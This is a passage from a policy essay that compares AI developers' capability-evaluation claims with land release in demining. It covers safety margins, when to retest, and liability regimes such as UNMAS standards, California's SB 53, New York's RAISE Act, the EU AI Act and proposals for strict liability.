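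If the price of a token halved every year, a user who could afford 10 million tokens at release could afford 50 million about two years and four months later. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* suggests that tests with a fixed budget may miss more as models advance, because newer models make better use of extra computation. A budget that was large enough to test one model may therefore be too small to test its successor.

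### When to test again

A developer can retest after a fixed interval or after a particular event. How long the interval should be depends on the safety margin. If the margin covers an improvement by a factor of *g*, and new tools and methods improve the model by a factor of *k* each year, the margin lasts for

*t* = ln *g* / ln *k*

years. A margin of four lasts two years if outside improvements double the model's performance each year, but only one year if they quadruple it.

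The formula assumes steady progress, but a new tool can bring a year's improvement in a day, so certain events should also trigger a new test before the fixed interval ends. Sensible triggers include a new public tool that raises the model's practice score, a large fall in the price of tokens, and a report that somebody has used the model for a task it failed before release. A developer can meet the European code of practice's request for such conditions with a vague sentence, but outsiders can tell when a new test is due only if the triggers are measurable.

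Safety policies do not always account fully for improvements to a model after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's policy a score of 25% on this. The policy's promise to test with an attacker's likely tools covers only those available on the day of the test. The review credited the policy for mentioning that automated AI research might produce unexpected improvements, but called for more detail on how the developer allowed for them, particularly in reasoning models, which often improve just by using more computation.

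A developer should also retest a model before changing what it can access, just as a German landowner investigates the ground before digging. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment that connected a language model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. A developer who plans to offer such a connection should first test the model with it, because the earlier test covered a model that could only describe a synthesis to a person.

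Repeating the whole evaluation each time would be expensive. A developer could keep the tasks the model came closest to solving and rerun only those whenever a promising tool appears. If the model then solved several, the developer would start a full evaluation. This would catch improvements in abilities the original tests covered, but not abilities nobody had thought to test.

### What would contradict a developer's claim

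Suppose a developer reports that its model never completed a certain attack in 59 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, and concludes that its success rate is below 5%. An outsider then completes the attack with the same tools in ten of 1,000 attempts. The claim still holds, because a rate of 1% is below 5%. If the outsider instead succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the claim is wrong. If the outsider needs 500 million tokens, or a tool that did not exist when the developer ran the tests, the claim remains true but may no longer justify the release.

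The developer could have disputed all three results if the claim had been vaguer. Precise claims are easier to prove wrong, so we learn more when attempts to disprove them fail.

The absence of a public contradiction after release would be weak evidence for most claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A criminal who gets a model to help with a weapon has good reason to keep quiet. Outside researchers can rarely test a closed model without its refusal training, so they may be unable to show that it has an ability its developer says it lacks. People also lose interest in an old model when a better one appears. Discoveries after release test the claim only if people are looking for the capability, able to find it and willing to report it.

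These conditions are easier to meet for a model with published weights. Anyone with the skill and equipment can repeat OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss, try to improve on it and publish the result. If several capable teams tried this and failed, that would support OpenAI's claim more than another test by OpenAI would.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If a dangerous capability is discovered after release, a developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model, just as an authority can fence off a field and search it again when someone finds a mine on released land. But a developer cannot recall published weights. It can only warn the organisations that attackers might target and decide not to publish the next model. It also has no record of how people use their copies, so it may learn of misuse much later or never.

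Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a capability level below the one considered hazardous. The required size of the buffer depends on how soon the developer can act. If outside improvements double a model's performance every year, a developer who hosts the model, retests it annually and can withdraw it at once needs a twofold margin, while one who publishes the weights and expects people to use them for five years needs a 32-fold margin.

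The margin also has to allow for the many people who might improve the model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-4's original training cost about $50 million, which few organisations could pay. A typical improvement would have cost less than 1% of that, or under $500,000, and the cheapest less than 0.01%, or under $5,000.

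## Who answers for a claim that proves wrong

A farmer who loses a foot to a mine on land that had been declared clear needs somebody to pay for the treatment. A hospital similarly needs compensation if an attacker uses an AI model to destroy its records after the developer said the model could not assist such an attack. The law can make somebody pay whenever such a claim proves false, or only if whoever made it was careless. Under demining standards, whoever declared the land clear is generally liable only if they were careless, and the state is expected to take responsibility for other accidents.

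### The rule for a missed mine

UNMAS's land release standard links an organisation's liability to whether it followed the agreed procedure. A mine on released land does not by itself make the organisation liable. If an investigation shows that it applied the national policy properly, and so made all reasonable effort, it is "in principle" not liable even if somebody dies. Four kinds of fault remove this protection:

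- The accident resulted from deliberate or criminal misconduct, gross negligence, recklessness or flagrant indifference to people's safety.
- The organisation lacked the accreditation or licence for the work that led to the release.
- It wilfully broke national policy or standards.
- It made gross procedural errors or departed grossly from the agreed process.

The rule does not clearly cover ordinary carelessness. If a tired deminer forgets one strip of a field and the supervisor doesn't notice, the organisation has not made all reasonable effort, but the mistake may not be gross either. UNMAS also writes that an organisation can be liable only while it is directly and currently responsible for an area. Read literally, this would rule out every claim after handover, including claims for the four faults. National law has to settle both points.

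UNMAS expects the state to accept liability for victims on all affected land, including land surveyors cancelled and land nobody suspected. A government that accepts a handover also implies that it considers the remaining risk tolerably low. The operator is therefore protected in return for searching as the state requires, and the state takes responsibility for anything the search misses.

### From report to finding

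In *International Mine Action Standard 10.60*, Evans describes the revised rules for investigating accidents. The team on site sends a report within minutes to summon help. Its organisation produces a factual report within 24 hours, and within ten days a lead investigator explains what happened and why. The previous edition allowed any formal investigation to wait until after the ten-day report, by which time much of the evidence at the scene could have gone.

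After deminers hand over land, the first report of an accident may come from a villager or the police. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks*, a 2025 brief, sets out what a national authority should do next. The authority first establishes whether the accident happened on released land. If so, investigators look for a "nonconformity", a failure to meet the requirements for releasing that land. If they find one, the authority acts to restore confidence in the land, for example by ordering another search. If they don't, it considers whether the accident has revealed an unknown contaminated area, checks for earlier finds nearby and decides whether people can keep using the land.

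The organisation itself, the national authority or an outsider independent of both can investigate an accident. Evans reports that the authority or an outsider should ideally investigate any death or serious injury. An outsider seems the better choice when the accident happens after handover, because the authority approved the operator, set the rules and accepted the land, and so may have its own mistakes to hide.

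Investigators collect physical evidence, witness statements and documents, and must base every conclusion on them. They also distinguish immediate causes from underlying ones. If the immediate cause was a forgotten strip of ground, the underlying cause might be that one supervisor had to watch six teams.

The standard suggests fixed meanings for words of confidence, such as 75% to 90% for "likely" and 40% to 60% for "possible". An investigator who is 70% sure has no word to use. Evans acknowledges this gap by suggesting that a later edition could cover the whole range. "Possible" is also awkward in court, because a common-law judge in a civil case normally asks whether something is more likely than not, and "possible" includes probabilities on both sides of 50%.

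Victims can use the finding only if they can see it. GICHD advises authorities to decide in advance whether an injured person's family may read the report and whether the authority may redact it. National laws often restrict access to police and military reports, according to *Accidents and field medical provision*.

### Where countries place the liability

GICHD's 2025 brief compares the national standards of four countries.

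| Country and date of standard | Operator's liability after handover | Who carries the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | Ends when the national committee formally accepts the land | The government |
| Laos, 2007 | Must clear the land again if a formal investigation finds that it fell short | Depends on national law and the contract |
| Lebanon, 2020 | Arises if an independent investigation finds misconduct or a failure to follow the process | The standard accepts the risk as tolerable if the operator made all reasonable effort |
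| Mozambique, 2002 | Continues, subject to national law and the contract | The national authority does not take it over |

In Laos, the order to clear land again binds only an operator that still exists. The country's regulator cannot award compensation, according to GICHD's *A Guide to Liability and Insurance in Mine Action* (2011), so an injured person has to go through the ordinary courts. In Lebanon, calling a risk tolerable settles the operator's position but does not cover an injured person's medical costs.

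In Croatia, the state and its mine action centre are jointly responsible to victims for damage, whether or not anyone was negligent, according to GICHD's 2011 guide. If the official investigation then finds the operator responsible, the state and the centre can demand that it repay the compensation. *Residual Risk Management* adds that the interior ministry may ask for more documents or fine the company that cleared the land.

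### One accident in two countries

Suppose a farmer called Hana drives a tractor over a mine two years after handover. Her treatment and lost income come to $60,000. Investigators find that a deminer forgot a strip two metres wide and that the supervisor signed the completion report without checking it.

In Jordan, the operator's liability ended when the government accepted the field, so Hana would claim against the government. How much she received would depend on Jordanian law. In Mozambique, the national authority has not taken over the risk, so she would claim against the operator that made the mistake. She might recover the full $60,000, but if the operator had closed or left the country, she might recover nothing.

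Now suppose that Hana has the same injury and costs, but the deminers searched the strip properly and the mine contained too little metal for any approved detector to find. In Jordan, her claim would still be against the government. In Mozambique, a negligence claim would fail, because a careful operator would have missed the mine too.

Jordan's rule is more lenient toward Hana, but also toward the careless operator. The operator faces no penalty for forgetting the strip unless the government withdraws its accreditation or gives it less work.

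### Should careful operators have protection?

An operator that had to pay for every missed mine would have good reason never to call a field finished. GICHD warns that fear of legal claims can make people hesitate to accept land at handover. An article in *The Journal of Conventional Weapons Destruction Issue 20.2* links fear of legal liability to a common waste of effort, in which deminers keep working on land that plainly contains no explosives. Farmers elsewhere then wait longer for land that does need clearing.

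Protection can also make people more honest. Evans thinks deminers report few near misses (events that could have hurt someone but didn't), possibly because they fear the consequences. The revised standard encourages authorities to collect these reports without punishing people who admit fault. An operator that can safely report a weak detector may do so before anyone is hurt.

One objection is that the rule can reward good records over good searching. In Lebanon, an operator avoids legal responsibility by documenting that it made all reasonable effort, so one that searched badly but kept perfect records might fare better than one that searched well but lost its logbooks. The rule also protects an operator that follows a bad national standard, since it did everything the authority asked.

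The lack of a standard can also protect people from being held responsible. After a mine killed three children in Sarajevo in April 2000, prosecutors charged the head of the mine action centre and the chief of civil protection with failing to organise the marking of the minefield. The court acquitted both. According to GICHD's 2011 guide, the court noted that marking signs were in short supply, that the minefield maps were only 60% reliable and that there was not yet an international standard for placing signs reliably.

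The more serious objection is that victims may get nothing. As the guide described it in 2011, Cambodia treated some land once suspected of holding mines as free of them if farmers had worked it with tractors for three years without an accident. Nobody was liable for that land, because officially it held no mines. If a mine exploded there, the authorities put the land back on the list for clearance, but this did not help the person injured.

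A Bosnian case shows how long it can take to win compensation in court. In February 2000, a mine killed Mustafa Šahman near the village of Vlasinje. His family sued the national mine action centre, a demining company and the United Nations refugee agency, which had funded and organised the clearance. The agency had immunity, and the case against the company did not proceed. The family argued that the centre had checked the land negligently before certifying it, and won. The centre appealed, and the judgment became final in June 2007, more than seven years after the death. The court awarded the family 43,700 convertible marks (about €22,300), plus interest and costs.

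GICHD's guide concludes that the state should be strictly liable after handover, meaning it pays whether or not anyone was careless. This spares the victim a difficult argument about negligence and may cost less overall. A 1966 French law already sets such a rule for mine clearance by public authorities. But a poor country with many mines may struggle to pay, and an operator that never pays has less reason to be careful. Croatia addresses the second problem by letting the state recover its costs from an operator at fault.

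### How a developer differs from a deminer

The case for protecting deminers from liability rests partly on who created the danger. An army laid the mines, and a deminer that removes 99 out of 100 leaves the land safer than it was. A developer that tests its model for a dangerous capability may have created that capability itself, in a product it intends to sell. An ammunition store may be a closer comparison. If a public authority's store explodes, French courts make the authority compensate the store's neighbours, even if nobody was negligent, because the authority created the hazard.

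On the other hand, most of the harms developers test for require someone else to commit a crime. English courts have traditionally not made property owners pay for crimes that strangers commit while unlawfully in control of the property. According to GICHD's guide, the courts will probably be stricter about mines once the owner has regained the land and had time to get it surveyed. A lawyer could similarly argue that a developer had time to test its model before release.

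Demining and AI also differ in whether the victim relied on the claim. According to the guide, a common-law court would almost certainly compensate a shepherd who walked onto mined land because a certificate wrongly called it clear, but would probably not compensate a neighbouring landowner who had merely wasted money by building in reliance on the certificate. The victim of a cyberattack has usually never read the developer's safety report, so a lawsuit based on reliance would fail, and the victim would have to argue instead that releasing the model was careless.

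### California's rule on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. A false statement made in good faith does not break these rules if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

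Both conditions must hold. Suppose that three developers each state that their model cannot help a novice make a known biological weapon, and all three are wrong:

- The first had test results showing that the model could help, and left them out. It did not act in good faith.
- The second believed its statement, but had asked the model only ten questions, with its refusal training still in place. It acted in good faith, but a court could find the statement unreasonable.
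- The third removed the refusals, trained the model on similar tasks and checked its method on models with a known hidden ability. The exception would probably protect it.

Under SB 53, responsibility therefore depends on the care taken, much as it does under the demining rule. But no authority has told the second developer beforehand how much testing would be reasonable. The developer would find out only if the state's attorney general took it to court.

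The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some important claims. It covers only foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The cyber template is about the claim that a model can't help a human hacker, so a false claim of that kind may fall outside the rule on catastrophic risk. A large developer could still break the law by misdescribing how it had followed its own framework.

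A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 records that late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Suppose $3 million of extra testing would reduce the chance of a wrong claim from 10% to 1%. Even if every wrong claim led to the maximum penalty, the testing would reduce the developer's expected penalties by only $90,000, or by $900,000 under the earlier maximum. If the developer instead had to pay for the harm, and a wrong claim caused $100 million of it on average, the testing would reduce its expected payments by $9 million.

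Punishing false statements might also encourage developers to say less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated this, and one thought the penalty would do more good than harm if the law also made developers say enough about the risks. The law does require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, but developers can still word these too vaguely to be proved false.

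Employees may notice a false statement before any outsider does. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can now report to the authorities if a developer makes materially false statements about its framework or fails to follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office has to review these reports, whereas a demining investigator takes control of the site and the evidence.

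### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in its RAISE Act. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, the bill as it stood before the governor signed it would have required companies to take reasonable precautions and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A developer could have broken that rule without saying anything false. The duties that take effect on 1 January 2027 look more like California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

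Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. An auditor can find poor testing before anyone is hurt, whereas a court usually sees it afterwards. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework will pass a developer that followed a weak one.

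The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers breach the Act by failing to meet their duties, so harm caused by a model may prompt an investigation but does not by itself prove a breach.

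### Negligence and strict liability

None of these laws is designed to compensate victims, who would normally have to bring a claim for negligence or under a strict-liability rule to recover their losses.

GICHD's guide explains that in a negligence case against a professional, a common-law court asks what a careful and competent member of the profession would have done, and whether this would have prevented the injury. The victim of an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the attacker used the developer's model, that the attack would have failed without it, and that better testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add safeguards. The developer holds much of the evidence, but if it published the weights, there may be no record of the attacker's use.

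Low industry standards also make negligence harder to prove, though not impossible. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, although few of their competitors carried them.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given courts more evidence for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a developer would have had to write a safety plan with objective criteria and have it audited every year. Courts would have considered the quality of the plan and whether the developer followed it.

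In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable by treating the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would then pay for the resulting harm however careful it had been. The parties would no longer need to argue about whether the testing was good enough, though they could still dispute whether the model caused the harm. Strict liability would deter too little if the damage exceeded everything the developer owned, so Weil suggests adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse.

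The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is a milder version. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was negligent. The developer can generally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. A developer could use this defence when no known elicitation method would have revealed the capability.

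| Law or proposal | Outcome or care? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Care, once a statement proves false | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Care, through published frameworks and incident reports | Fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | Care | Annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act | Care | Limits on sale and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
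| Negligence | Care, once harm occurs | Compensation |
| EU product liability | Outcome, if the product was defective | Compensation |
| Weil's strict liability | Outcome | Compensation and sometimes punitive damages |

### What no public authority yet does for AI

A deminer can rely on the rule about reasonable effort because a public authority defines that effort, accepts the land and takes over the remaining risk. Usually, no public authority does any of these things for an AI developer.

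To define sufficient effort, an agency would need staff who could test models themselves and revise the rules as methods improve. Its standard might specify how many control models a test must detect, what further training evaluators must try and how many tokens they must allow. The EU comes closest, but its code of practice leaves developers to propose much of the standard. ARI wants American agencies to have the power to start setting standards and hold companies to them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its rules depended on a model's size and cost instead of how people used it, and that they could give the public a false sense of security. A standard can also go out of date within months, and a developer that met it could then cite its official compliance to defend a poor search.

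Accepting a model would mean that a named official, with the power to refuse, approved a particular version for particular users. The official would need access to the version without refusal training, and probably more time than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1. Developers would object to the delay. Meta, which publishes model weights, opposed SB 1047 partly because it feared that liability for what others did with its models would discourage open releases. Officials might object too. The Bosnian mine action centre had to pay after it certified a field, and an official who expects similar blame may refuse every model or keep demanding more tests.

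A demining operator leaves after handing a field to its owner, but a developer that hosts its model still controls it after release. If the developer's responsibility ended at release, it would lose its reason to watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights is more like handing over a field, because the developer gives up control.

Whoever takes over the remaining risk would need money to cover the losses. Suppose developers release 30 models a year, and each is used for one year with an expected harm of $150,000. A levy of $150,000 per model would raise $4.5 million a year, enough to cover the average annual harm. But a single attack that caused $50 billion of damage would use up more than 11,000 years of payments, so taxpayers would have to cover nearly all of it. The United States shares out such losses from nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, which has operators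 carry insurance and contribute jointly to larger claims but limits their total liability.

Taxpayers could reasonably object to insuring a profitable company against the dangers of its own product, and supporters of strict liability would add that a cap gives developers less reason to be careful. A government could partly answer these objections by copying Croatia, paying victims first and then recovering the money from any developer whose testing fell short. It could also charge a higher levy for models with weaker evidence of safety, which would give developers a reason to test well even when nobody expects to detect poor testing.
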